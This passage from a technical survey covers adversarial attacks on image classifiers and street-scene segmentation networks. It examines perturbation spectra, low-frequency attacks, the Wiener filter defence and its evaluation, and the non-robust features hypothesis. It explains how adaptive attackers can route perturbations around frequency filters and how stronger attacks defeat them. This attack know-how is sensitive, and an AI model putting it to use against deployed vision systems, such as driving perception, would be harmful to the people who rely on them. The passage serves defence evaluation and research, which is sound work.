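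PGD perturbations tend to occupy the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive, because PGD follows the gradient, which is largest at those frequencies. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the spectra of PGD perturbations closely matched the spectra of the networks' gradients. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were most sensitive to high frequencies, networks trained on photographs of house numbers to low ones, and most ImageNet networks to a wide range with a peak in the middle. Adding a training penalty that made networks respond mainly to middle frequencies also moved the PGD perturbations against them to middle frequencies. This intervention is stronger evidence for the link than a comparison of datasets, which differ in many ways at once.

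The measured spectrum of a perturbation also depends on how the attack computes it. L-infinity attacks use only the sign of the gradient, and Maiya and colleagues note that taking the sign turns some low-frequency content into high-frequency content. For example, taking the sign of a smooth wave with a period of eight pixels gives four positive pixels followed by four negative ones. The smooth wave contains only one frequency, one cycle per eight pixels, but the stepped wave also has a component at three cycles per eight pixels, with 41% of the amplitude. Some of the fine texture in PGD perturbations may therefore come from taking the sign and contribute little to fooling the network.

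### Filtering attacked images and swapping bands

In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (June 2025), Chen, Yang and colleagues compared convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small learned filters over the image, with vision transformers (ViTs), which cut it into patches and relate the patches to one another. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD at 8/255, applied low-pass filters with many cutoffs and measured accuracy at each.

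For CNNs, accuracy on attacked images rose as the filter let more frequencies through, peaked at around 40%, and then fell to 0% with no filtering. At low cutoffs, the networks did about equally badly on clean and attacked images, which suggests that blurring caused the errors. ViTs showed a similar pattern, but even at low cutoffs their accuracy was 10 to 20 percentage points lower on attacked images than on clean ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that perturbations act mainly through middle and high frequencies in CNNs and through low and middle frequencies in ViTs.

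The difference may not hold for transformers in general. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that a ViT trained on ImageNet was sensitive to middle and high frequencies. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that an ImageNet ViT relied less on high frequencies than the naturally trained CIFAR-10 model, but more on middle frequencies than the two other ImageNet models in the comparison.

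Chen and colleagues suggest that simply filtering out the middle and high frequencies can effectively reduce the vulnerability of CNNs. A peak of 40% is weak support for this, because the attackers did not know about the filter and the best cutoff can be identified only after testing every cutoff. The filter also damages the image. Krishnamachari and colleagues measured the effect of this damage on networks trained without a filter. Keeping roughly the lowest two thirds of the frequency range lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.9% to 78.1%, and keeping somewhat less than half lowered it to 24.9%. On 25 classes of ImageNet, keeping only the lowest third lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 77.2%.

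Swapping frequency bands between attacked and clean images avoids this confusion between a damaged image and a remaining perturbation, because no image content is missing. Chen and colleagues combined the low frequencies of an attacked image with the high frequencies of its clean original, and also built the opposite hybrids. They tested both kinds on ResNet-18, a small CNN, using CIFAR-10. As they took more of the spectrum from the attacked image, accuracy fell gradually from the clean level to the attacked level. The middle and high frequencies caused most of the accuracy loss in the naturally trained network, while the low and middle frequencies caused most of it in an adversarially trained one. Chen and colleagues did not report this experiment for a ViT, so the evidence on transformers comes only from filtering.

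### Attacks confined to low frequencies

An attacker can restrict the search to low frequencies. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, did this by taking the DCT of the whole perturbation, keeping only the lowest-frequency coefficients and setting the others to zero. The attacker then optimises the remaining coefficients, so every resulting perturbation is smooth.

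A low-pass filter whose cutoff lies above the frequencies of all these waves removes detail from the image x but leaves the perturbation r unchanged, so g(r) = r and the filtered image is g(x) + r. Blurring does little better, since averaging three neighbouring pixels weakens a wave 64 pixels long by only 0.3%.

Adversarial perturbations can succeed using only a small number of low-frequency components. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Guo, Frank and Weinberger restricted the Carlini–Wagner attack to 2,352 low-frequency coefficients, one sixty-fourth as many, and it still fooled ResNet-50 on every image. It succeeded on 95.5% of images with 588 coefficients and on 56% with 147. The restriction to 2,352 coefficients raised the typical change per colour value from about 1.3 levels out of 255 to about 2.1.

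They then placed either JPEG compression at quality 75 or rounding to 3 bits in front of the network and tested an attack that uses only the system's final label. The ordinary version of the attack made no progress against either filter. The low-frequency version reduced the typical change to about 8 levels within 30,000 queries and did not require knowledge of which filter was in place.

In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) studied the four best defences from a 2017 competition, each of which placed a filter in front of adversarially trained networks. The filters were a learned denoiser, the random resizing and padding of Xie and colleagues, a set of shifts and rotations, and a median filter. The researchers computed attacks at 16/255 on an adversarially trained network without a filter. The low-frequency attacks, which kept 18.3% of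 the frequency components, succeeded far more often than unrestricted ones against the filtered systems. They succeeded as often against the network with the winning denoiser as against the same network without it.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether low-frequency attacks did better simply because they searched fewer dimensions. They restricted attacks to the same number of high-frequency, mid-frequency or randomly chosen components, and all three generally did worse than the low-frequency attack. Low frequencies gave no advantage against undefended networks or on CIFAR-10. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, restricting the attack to the lowest 8 by 8 components cut its success rate from 54.6% to 37.0%.

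Low-frequency perturbations can also be easier to see. Sharma and colleagues found theirs visible at a budget of 16/255, although people could still recognise the objects. Maiya and colleagues describe low-frequency perturbations on the larger datasets as imperceptible, but their ImageNet experiments used 4/255, which probably explains the disagreement.

The extra strength that a low-frequency attack needs varies greatly between networks. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a low-frequency attack on CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, needed a budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack at 2/255. The low-frequency attack also left visible wavy patterns. For CLIP, a low-pass filter could therefore force an attacker to make the perturbation much more conspicuous.

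Attacks on another vision-language model showed no such advantage. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) confined PGD to low or high frequencies when attacking Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about images, and both versions were highly effective. But random noise also changed about half of the model's answers, whichever frequencies it occupied, so the result is little evidence of how much an attacker gains by optimising a perturbation in one band.

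Low-frequency perturbations can also arise when the attacker is not trying to evade a filter. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes a method that alters an image's internal representation in a generative model instead of its pixels. The model's decoder tends to turn these alterations into smooth patterns, so their spectrum is concentrated near frequency zero.

### What a frequency filter may assume

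A filter designer can reasonably assume that a given gradient attack on a given network will produce perturbations with a characteristic average spectrum. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that a network's sensitivity to each frequency varied little from image to image, so a modest sample of images should be enough to estimate it. The estimate may include features of the architecture, such as grid-shaped artefacts. It is not reliable for a network trained on different data, and adversarial training can shift the perturbations from high frequencies to low ones.

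Images and adversarial perturbations overlap across much of the frequency spectrum, so a low-pass filter with a sharp cutoff removes useful image detail above the cutoff and leaves the part of the perturbation below it intact. A filter can instead reduce each frequency by a different amount, based on how strong typical images and typical perturbations are measured to be at that frequency. Such a filter is suited to the attacks used in those measurements, and an attacker who knows the filter can move the perturbation to the frequencies it reduces least.

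## How does the Wiener filter defence for semantic segmentation work?

A Wiener filter multiplies each frequency component of an image by a gain between 0 and 1. The gain is close to 1 at frequencies where the image is much stronger than the noise and close to 0 where the noise dominates. Engineers have long used such filters to remove noise from images and speech. Kapoor and colleagues fitted one to adversarial perturbations and placed it in front of two networks that segment street scenes.

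### Grids and boxes in the spectrum

The group first compared the spectra of clean and attacked images. An attack on ICNet added a grid of regularly spaced peaks. The grid remained when they averaged spectra over all 2,975 Cityscapes training images. It appeared with every attack they tried, even though the attacks had different goals, and it changed little with the budget or the number of steps. Perturbations against the other network, FCN, had a box-shaped pattern that was also much the same across images and attacks.

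The grid pattern therefore seems to come from the network. ICNet processes an image at three resolutions and resizes its data at six places by bilinear interpolation, which computes each new value as a weighted average of its nearest neighbours. When Kapoor and colleagues changed only the interpolation method at these places, the grid changed, and more advanced methods made it weaker.

A simplified case shows how resizing can produce a grid. If a layer shrinks the image by reading only every fourth pixel, the gradient through that layer reaches only those pixels. In a row of eight, the attack might then add 8 to the first and fifth pixels and nothing to the others. The Fourier coefficients of this perturbation are 16 at every even frequency and 0 at every odd one. A pattern that repeats at regular intervals in the image always has evenly spaced peaks in its spectrum, and in two dimensions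 these peaks form a grid. A real perturbation contains much more than the grid, because bilinear interpolation reads more pixels and the gradient through ICNet's high-resolution branch reaches the rest.

The cause of the box pattern is less clear. Most of FCN's layers reduce resolution, and aiming one of the attacks at different layers changed that attack's pattern only slightly. Kapoor and colleagues did not test each layer type separately.

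The grid may cause little of the damage. It could be a by-product of how gradients pass through resizing layers, and the network might still fail with the grid removed.

### The gain with the least squared error

The filter treats each frequency separately. Let X be the clean image's Fourier coefficient at some frequency and R the perturbation's. The attacked image has the coefficient X + R, the filter multiplies it by a gain G, and the remaining error is

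$$G(X+R) - X = GR - (1-G)X$$

GR is the part of the perturbation that gets through, and (1 − G)X is the part of the image that the filter takes away. A lower gain removes more of both. If X and R are uncorrelated, the product of the two terms averages to zero, and the mean squared error is

$$E(G) = (1-G)^2\,|X|^2 + G^2\,|R|^2$$

Engineers call |X|² and |R|² the power of the image and of the perturbation at that frequency. The error is smallest where its derivative with respect to G is zero:

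$$-2(1-G)\,|X|^2 + 2G\,|R|^2 = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad G = \frac{|X|^2}{|X|^2 + |R|^2}$$

The gain can also be written as SNR/(1 + SNR), where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio |X|²/|R|². It is 0.5 where the image and perturbation are equally strong, and 1 where there is no perturbation.

The derivation assumes that the output depends linearly on the input, that the image and perturbation have zero mean, and that they are uncorrelated. The last assumption is doubtful for an adversarial perturbation, because most attacks compute it from the image. Kapoor and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing out that perturbations transfer between networks, but this is little evidence of how a perturbation relates to the image it was made for.

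### A worked example

Suppose an image has only two frequencies, a broad wave and a fine one. The broad wave has a power of 10,000 in the image and 100 in the perturbation. The fine wave has a power of 100 in the image and 300 in the perturbation.

| | Broad wave | Fine wave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image power | 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 |
| Perturbation power | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Gain | 0.99 | 0.25 | |
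| Perturbation power after filtering | 98 | 19 | 117 |
| Error from lost image content | 1 | 56 | 57 |
| Squared error after filtering | 99 | 75 | 174 |

Without a filter, the squared error is 400, all of it from the perturbation. The filter reduces the error to 174, almost entirely by suppressing the fine wave, but in doing so it also removes much of the image's own fine detail. On a clean image, that lost detail is the only source of error, and the squared error is 57.

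An attacker who knows the gains can put all 400 units into the broad wave, which an L2 budget allows. The filter multiplies power by the square of the gain, so about 392 of the 400 units survive. The filter also still removes 57 units of image detail, so the total error is 449, compared with 400 without the filter.

The filter does make the fine wave harder to use. To get 300 units through at a gain of 0.25, the attacker would have to send in 4,800, sixteen times as much. A Wiener filter therefore pushes attackers towards frequencies with a high gain, and it protects the network only as far as the network is hard to fool at those frequencies.

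### From one image to any image

The formula needs the power of the clean image and of the perturbation separately, but a deployed system receives only their sum and may not even know whether there is a perturbation. Kapoor and colleagues therefore computed the gains in advance. They attacked every training image, worked out the best gain at each frequency for that image and averaged the results. For an attack a and N images, this gives

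$$G^{(a)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\mathrm{SNR}_n^{(a)}}{1+\mathrm{SNR}_n^{(a)}}$$

The combined filter is the average of six such filters, one for each attack. In use, the system applies the stored gains to every incoming image.

The DFT here runs over height, width and the three colour channels. Including the channels separates waves that brighten red, green and blue together from waves that change the colours relative to one another, so the filter can give the two kinds different gains. At the full Cityscapes resolution of 2048 by 1024 pixels, the filter stores nearly 6.3 million gains.

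Averaging the gains works well only if the signal-to-noise ratio at each frequency is similar from image to image, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if the perturbation has a power of 100 at some frequency in two images, and the images have powers of 100 and 10,000 at that frequency, the best individual gains are 0.50 and 0.99, which average 0.745. Applying this average to both images gives a total squared error of about 768, compared with 200 without a filter and 196 with the best single gain for the pair, 0.98. The stable grid makes the perturbation's power predictable, but the image's power also has to be fairly predictable.

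The combined filter also requires different attacks to have similar ratios. Anyone who replaces ICNet with another network has to recompute the gains.

### Six attacks and five rival filters

Kapoor and colleagues used an existing version of ICNet and trained FCN themselves. They tested both on the 500 validation images of Cityscapes with six attacks, each of 20 steps:

- A momentum version of the fast gradient sign method, which combines each new gradient with a running total of earlier ones. One variant targeted cars and the other pedestrians.
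- A targeted attack by Metzen and colleagues, also with one variant for cars and one for pedestrians.
- Iterative Mirror, which tries to confuse the network.
- An attack by Mopuri and colleagues, which needs no images. It looks for a single perturbation that produces strong activations inside the network and adds it to every picture.

The L-infinity budget was 10 levels out of 255 for every attack on ICNet and 40 for the Metzen and Iterative Mirror attacks on FCN.

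The five comparison filters were JPEG at quality 90, JPEG2000, non-local means, a 3 by 3 median and rounding to 5 bits. The researchers took the settings from earlier work or searched for good ones.

The table gives mIoU in per cent, with the attacked scores averaged over the six attacks. The momentum filter is the Wiener filter fitted only to the car version of the momentum attack.

| Filter | ICNet, clean | ICNet, attacked | FCN, clean | FCN, attacked |
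|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 40.2 | 48.5 | 25.3 |
| Wiener, combined | 66.8 | 45.9 | 48.2 | 31.8 |
| Wiener, momentum | 65.5 | 48.2 | 48.1 | 31.9 |
| Non-local means | 65.5 | 46.0 | 48.0 | 29.2 |
| Median | 67.1 | 41.8 | 48.4 | 28.2 |
| JPEG | 67.0 | 41.0 | 48.1 | 27.7 |
| JPEG2000 | 67.3 | 40.2 | 48.5 | 27.4 |
| 5-bit rounding | 62.1 | 39.6 | 46.4 | 27.4 |
| Wiener, combined, then non-local means | 65.2 | 51.2 | 47.8 | 33.8 |

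On ICNet, the combined filter raised the score under attack by about 6 points, and the momentum filter raised it by about 8. The combined filter lowered the clean score by only 0.5 points.

Kapoor and colleagues report gains on FCN of about 3 points for the combined filter and 3.4 for the momentum filter, but these figures appear to come from an averaging error. Their unfiltered average of 28.56% matches the mean of the clean score and the six attacked scores, while their filtered averages leave out the clean score. Without filtering, the six attacked scores alone average 25.25%, so the gains are about 6.5 and 6.7 points. The same correction raises the gain of non-local means on FCN from 0.6 points to 3.9.

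### How much of the damage did the filter undo?

The attacks lowered ICNet's score by 27 points on average, and the combined filter restored about a fifth of that. The results varied widely between attacks. The two Metzen attacks lowered the score only slightly, from 67.3% to 64.6% and 65.7%, so there was little to restore. The car version of the momentum attack lowered it to 20.2%. The combined filter raised this to 28.8%, the momentum filter to 32.5%, and the combined filter followed by non-local means to 35.9%.

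The mIoU is also a weak measure of an attack on pedestrians because it averages over classes. Cityscapes has 19 scored classes, so a complete failure on one lowers the mIoU by only about 5 points. A car's system could miss every pedestrian and still score above 60%.

Kapoor and colleagues also computed an ideal Wiener filter for each attacked image, using the true power of the image and its perturbation. No deployed system could do this, and they present it as an upper limit. With this filter, ICNet scored 49.4% averaged over the attacks and 36.0% under the car version of the momentum attack. Even with the true power at each frequency, the network stayed far below its clean score, because the filter can weaken a frequency but cannot separate the image from the perturbation within it.

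The pixel errors also indicate that much of the perturbation still reached the network after filtering. Before filtering, the mean squared difference between attacked and clean ICNet images was 78.8, or a typical error of 8.9 levels. The combined filter reduced the typical error to 7.7 levels and the ideal filter to 6.9, though some of the remaining error is lost image detail.

The Wiener formula minimises the squared error between images, which is also an imperfect guide to the segmentation mistakes the defence needs to minimise. The momentum filter left a larger mean squared error than the combined filter (66.0 compared with 59.2), yet the network scored higher with it. Under Iterative Mirror, the network's score with the momentum filter was 53.8%, above the supposed upper limit of 50.3%.

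### The case for generalisation

Kapoor and colleagues argue that their filter should work against attacks it was not fitted to, because the pattern it suppresses comes from the network rather than from any particular attack. Their best evidence is that the momentum filter, which was fitted to only one of the six attacks, outperformed the filter fitted to all six. However, one of the other five attacks differed from the fitted one only in its target.

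Its advantage over the combined filter may simply be that it filters more strongly. It changed clean ICNet images by a mean squared difference of 24.0, compared with 11.4 for the combined filter, and lowered the clean score by 1.7 points instead of 0.5. A filter fitted to the pedestrian version of the Metzen attack changed clean images by only 4.4 and gained only 3 points. The momentum filter's gain also fell from 8 points to 5 when the researchers fitted it to attacks with a budget of 5 and tested it at 10.

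Comparing the momentum filter with non-local means is a fairer test of whether knowing the attack's spectrum helps. Non-local means uses no information about the attack, and its clean score is almost exactly the same as the momentum filter's on both networks. Under attack, the momentum filter scored 2.1 points higher on ICNet and 2.8 points higher on FCN, so using the measured spectrum seems to help against these attacks.

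The comparisons with JPEG2000 and JPEG are less informative. JPEG2000 left ICNet's results on clean images unchanged to two decimal places, so it barely filtered them at that setting, and JPEG at quality 90 is also mild. The table therefore doesn't show how the Wiener filter compares with stronger compression.

The researchers also attacked ICNet with a perturbation limited by its L2 norm, using a filter derived from L-infinity attacks. The Wiener filter outperformed all five methods it was compared with. The L2 budget of 5,000 allows a typical change of about 2 levels per value across the 6.3 million colour values of a full-resolution image, much less than in the main tests. The result therefore supports the claim that the pattern persists across norms, but only for a fairly weak perturbation.

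Driving systems must also handle images that are degraded but not attacked. The dissertation *Improving Robustness of Perception DNNs in Various Domains* (Kapoor, 2025) lists sensor noise, photometric changes and motion blur alongside adversarial attacks. The 2020 tables cover only clean and attacked images. A fixed filter applies the same gains to a blurred frame, whose fine detail is already weak, and the 0.5-point loss on good clean images doesn't show how large the loss would be on blurred ones.

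### The white-box test

All the attacks so far targeted the network alone. For the white-box test, Kapoor and colleagues included each filter in the attack using BPDA, which relies on a smooth approximation of the filter. They used the momentum attack on ICNet with a budget of 10 and 20 steps. The combined Wiener filter kept a higher score than any other single filter, and adding non-local means gave the strongest defence. In the first version of their paper, they also noted that the Wiener filter loses relatively more under BPDA, but they later dropped this remark.

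An attacker does not need BPDA for this filter. The Wiener filter is linear, and the attacker can compute its gradient exactly:

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) = g\big(\nabla_z L(f(z), y)\big), \qquad z = g(x)$$

The attacker filters the image, computes the network's gradient there and passes that gradient through the same filter. This adds little computation to each step. The filter weakens the grid frequencies in the gradient just as it does in the image, which steers the attack towards frequencies that the filter lets through. The grid that Kapoor and colleagues measured comes from attacks on the unfiltered network, so it need not appear when the attack also targets the filter. This weakens the argument from generalisation, because the six attacks in the main tests all used gradients or activations of the unfiltered network.

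BPDA usually treats the filter as the identity when computing gradients. Against a Wiener filter, this would waste part of the perturbation budget on frequencies the filter suppresses, so using the exact gradient should give a stronger attack.

The settings of the momentum attack raise another doubt. At each step, the attack multiplies the running total of past gradients by a momentum factor before adding the new one. Kapoor and colleagues list a factor of 10. In the usual formula, the first gradient then keeps about 90% of the total weight, however many steps follow. The attack can therefore hardly change direction after the first step, and it behaves much like one step repeated 20 times. The test shows only that the filter retains some benefit against one weak adaptive attack.

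### Stronger attacks on segmentation

Researchers have since developed much stronger attacks on segmentation networks. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) object that the Wiener filter's developers tested it only with limited attack budgets, and that stronger tests had already defeated similar filters for image classifiers. They did not attack the Wiener filter themselves, so their evidence against it is indirect.

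Their own attack, SEA, uses three loss functions that focus it on pixels that are not yet misclassified. One drops misclassified pixels from the loss. Another does the same but gives more weight to rare classes, because the mIoU counts all classes equally. The third uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two probability distributions, whose gradient fades to zero as the wrong prediction for a pixel becomes more confident. SEA runs each version for 300 steps and keeps the most damaging results. The first 90 steps use twice the permitted perturbation budget, the next 90 use one and a half times, and the last 120 stay within it. Starting with a larger budget helps the search avoid getting stuck.

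The choice of loss makes a large difference even with the same number of steps. Croce and colleagues attacked an ordinary segmentation network on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, with a budget of only 0.5/255. The network's clean mIoU was 77.2%. After 300 steps, the earlier CosPGD attack reduced it to 24.0%, while the new loss that favours rare classes reduced it to 10.1%. The full SEA attack reduced it to 8.6%, and to 0.6% at a budget of 1/255.

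That last figure matters for the Wiener filter, although the network and images were different. The combined filter reduced the typical pixel error from 8.9 levels to 7.7. If a well-made perturbation of at most 1 level can destroy a segmentation, a filter that leaves errors of several levels has to remove precisely the harmful part of the perturbation. An adaptive attacker will try to keep that part at frequencies where the filter's gain is high.

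In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) tested networks on Cityscapes by running ten attacks on every image with a budget of 8/255 and keeping the most damaging result for each image. The scores of two normally trained networks, PSPNet and DeepLabv3, fell from 66.3% and 67.0% on clean images to 0.00%. On DeepLabv3, a single attack that made the output as unlike the true labels as possible was enough to bring the average score per image to zero.

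By comparison, the momentum attack left the unfiltered ICNet with 20% mIoU at a larger budget. Part of the gap may come from the different networks and the attack's narrower goal of targeting a particular class. But the comparison suggests that the filter's gains of 6 to 8 points started from a baseline that a stronger attack would have pushed close to zero. The original tests give no way to infer how much of those gains would remain.

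Halmosi and colleagues also found that several adversarially trained networks were much less robust than their developers had reported. Networks trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images scored about 60 to 64% on clean Cityscapes images, which is close to normal, but fell to 0.04% or less under the ten attacks. Networks trained only on attacked images scored up to about 21% under the attacks, but only 31 to 35% on clean images. A filter that lowers the clean score by half a point would be an unusually good trade-off if its protection held up against the same attacks.

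They also identified a problem with the usual score, pooled mIoU. It pools the pixels of each class over all images, so large objects count for more than small ones. On PASCAL VOC, one of the more robust networks scored 32.8% under attack on the pooled measure, but only 13.2% when they computed the score for each image and then averaged. The attacks had erased small objects and left large ones partly intact. A filter's gain in pooled mIoU could likewise come mainly from large objects rather than small ones, such as distant pedestrians in a street scene.

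### Perturbations made on another network

An attacker without access to the target network can compute a perturbation on a substitute and hope that it transfers. This is a particular difficulty for a Wiener filter because the pattern it suppresses may not match the substitute's. For example, perturbations made on FCN have a box pattern, while the ICNet filter suppresses a grid. Kapoor and colleagues tested each filter only on perturbations computed on the network it protects, so their results don't show how much a mismatch would weaken the defence.

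Transfer attacks on segmentation have also become much stronger. Many of them shift, resize or shuffle parts of the image while computing gradients, to avoid relying on quirks of the substitute network. *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* showed that earlier versions performed poorly on segmentation because they moved the image without moving the map of correct labels with it, so the gradient pushed pixels away from the wrong classes. Moving both together cut mIoU on Cityscapes from 24.5% to 11.3%, averaged over four such attacks and two substitute networks.

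In one of these experiments, the researchers computed perturbations on DeepLabV3 with a budget of 10/255 and 10 steps, then tested them on nine networks, including DeepLabV3 itself. The networks averaged 66.2% on clean images. The SIA attack, with the labels aligned, reduced this to 6.6%. JPEG at quality 90, the setting Kapoor and colleagues used, raised it only to 7.6%, and rounding to 6 bits left it at 6.6%. More steps helped the attacks only marginally, so the low step count in the older Wiener tests may matter less than the choice of loss and the way the attack accumulated gradients.

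The 2026 study did not test a Wiener filter or non-local means, which had both done better than JPEG on ICNet. Random shifts and resizing may also weaken a grid tied to exact pixel positions, which would leave less for a filter fitted to that grid to remove.

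## Can a filter remove a perturbation made of useful features?

The filters described so far rest on the idea that a perturbation is foreign to the image and that a good enough rule could remove it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) challenged this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, arguing that ordinary images contain patterns that predict the label well, but that people do not notice them and a small perturbation can reverse them. A network trained for accuracy learns these patterns along with the visible ones. If an attack works by reversing them, a filter that suppresses them also removes information the network uses on clean images.

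### Useful and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function φ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. They scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,\varphi(x)\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

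It is robustly useful if it still agrees when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation for every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|r\|\le\epsilon} y\,\varphi(x+r)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature agrees with the label on average for clean images, but under attack that average falls below zero, so the feature points to the wrong class. Ordinary training does not discourage a network from using such a feature, because the loss on clean images depends only on how well the feature predicts the label.

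Whether a feature counts as robust depends on the perturbation budget, epsilon. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed that for a linear feature (a weighted sum of pixel values), the average under attack equals the clean average minus epsilon times a constant set by the weights. Any linear feature therefore becomes non-robust once epsilon is large enough.

### Learning from mislabelled images

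To test whether perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network normally, then perturbed every training image until that network assigned it to a chosen wrong class. They relabelled each image with the wrong class and trained a new network on these images alone. To a person, they look like ordinary pictures with incorrect labels. On CIFAR-10, the researchers limited each perturbation to an L2 norm of 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This is a typical change of about 2.3 levels out of 255 per colour value.

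In one version they picked the wrong class at random for each image. In the other they always used the next class in the list, so every dog was labelled "frog". They tested the new networks on normal, correctly labelled images. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the last column is for a nine-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3 | 96.6 |
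| Perturbed, random wrong labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, fixed wrong labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The new network could only have learned to recognise real frogs from the perturbations that had turned other pictures into "frogs", so those perturbations must share features with real frog pictures.

The version with fixed labels is the harder test because the visible content of the training images is consistently paired with the wrong label. A network that learned from the visible dogs would label real dogs as frogs. The trained network agreed with the true labels on 43.7% of test images and with the shifted labels on only 16.2%, so it relied more on the perturbations than on the visible objects. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to compute the perturbations, the result reversed: agreement was 5.8% with the true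 labels and 65.5% with the shifted ones.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) replicated the CIFAR-10 result, with 62.0% for random labels and 33.4% for fixed ones. The result also fits Yin and colleagues' finding that networks can classify high-pass-filtered photographs in which people see almost nothing.

### Removing the features from the training set

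In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to build a training set without the non-robust features. They started from an adversarially trained network, which should rely mostly on robust features. For each training image x, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the network's last layer before the output. They then gave the adjusted image the label of x. Any other pattern in it came from the unrelated image, so it had no connection with the label.

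They then trained new networks in the ordinary way and attacked them with L2 perturbations. The table shows accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test set.

| Training | Clean | Attacked, budget 0.25 | Attacked, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, normal images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, "robustified" images | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Adversarial, normal images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |

The new network gained considerable robustness without adversarial training of its own, although building its training set required an adversarially trained network. As a control, the researchers built another set the same way from the activations of a normally trained network. Training on that set gave 87.7% clean accuracy and almost no robustness.

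Later tests found less robustness under L-infinity attacks. Crawford and colleagues measured robustness of 42.2% at a budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network at 8/255. They found that most successful attacks on the new network at 8/255 exploited useful features again. They think a network can learn non-robust features even from images made to contain robust ones.

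The experiment is weak support for input filtering, because it changed what the network learned. The network trained on the robustified images did not learn to rely on the patterns missing from them. An input filter is instead applied to a network that has already been trained and relies heavily on those patterns. Weakening them removes information the network uses, and whatever remains of them still has a large influence on the output.

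### A worked example with two features

Suppose a classifier has to tell class +1 from class −1 using two independent, normally distributed features. In class +1, feature A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while feature B has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. In class −1 the means are −1 and −0.1. The attacker may shift each feature by up to 0.2.

On clean images, B's sign matches the label 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for A. But a shift of 0.2 covers the whole distance between B's two means and only a small part of the distance between A's.

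A feature like B can arise from many weak patterns. For example, 400 independent patterns might each have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Each one alone gives the right label only 54% of the time, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.05 and is exactly as reliable as B. Shifting every pattern by 0.2 also shifts the average by 0.2. If a filter removed half of the patterns, the average of the rest would still be right 92% of the time, and the same attack would still reverse it. Goh built useful, non-robust features from CIFAR-10 images in a similar way, by adding up many individually weak linear features.

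The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. This gives a weight of 1 for A and 0.1/0.0025 = 40 for B:

$$s = A + 40B$$

For class +1, the score has a mean of 1 + 4 = 5 and a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so its standard deviation is 2.24. The answer is correct when the score is positive, which happens 98.7% of the time. The attacker lowers both features by 0.2, which lowers the score by 0.2 × 41 = 8.2. The mean falls to −3.2 and accuracy to 7.6%.

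Now put a filter in front of this classifier that multiplies B by some fraction and leaves A alone. The classifier keeps its weights.

| What the filter does to B | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacked accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7 | 7.6 |
| Halves it | 98.3 | 19.8 |
| Cuts it to a fifth | 95.3 | 50.0 |
| Cuts it to a tenth | 91.5 | 65.3 |
| Deletes it | 84.1 | 78.8 |

Halving B barely lowers clean accuracy, but the system still misclassifies four out of five attacked images. Accuracy on attacked images is high only when the filter removes nearly all of B, which lowers clean accuracy by more than 14 points. These figures are the same whether or not the attacker knows about the filter, because lowering both features is the worst attack on class +1 in every row.

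No filter that uses only B can undo the attack. The attack shifts B's mean in class +1 from 0.1 to −0.1 without changing its spread, which gives B the same distribution as in clean images of class −1. The filter therefore cannot distinguish an attacked image of one class from a clean image of the other. To restore the right value, a filter would have to classify the image itself using A, which is the weaker evidence.

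Deleting B is also wrong if the attack budget is small. With a budget of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the unfiltered classifier keeps 90.6% accuracy under attack, while the one without B keeps 82.9%. B is a robust feature at that budget, and deleting it lowers both clean and attacked accuracy. A designer must therefore choose a budget before deciding how strongly to filter.

### How adversarial training makes the same trade

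Ilyas and colleagues analysed adversarial training in a similar setting, with two normally distributed classes and an attacker limited by the L2 norm. The trained classifier learns the true class means but behaves as if the features varied more than they do. For independent features, their result replaces each true variance v with

$$v_r = \frac{v}{2} + t + \sqrt{t\,v + \frac{v^2}{4}}$$

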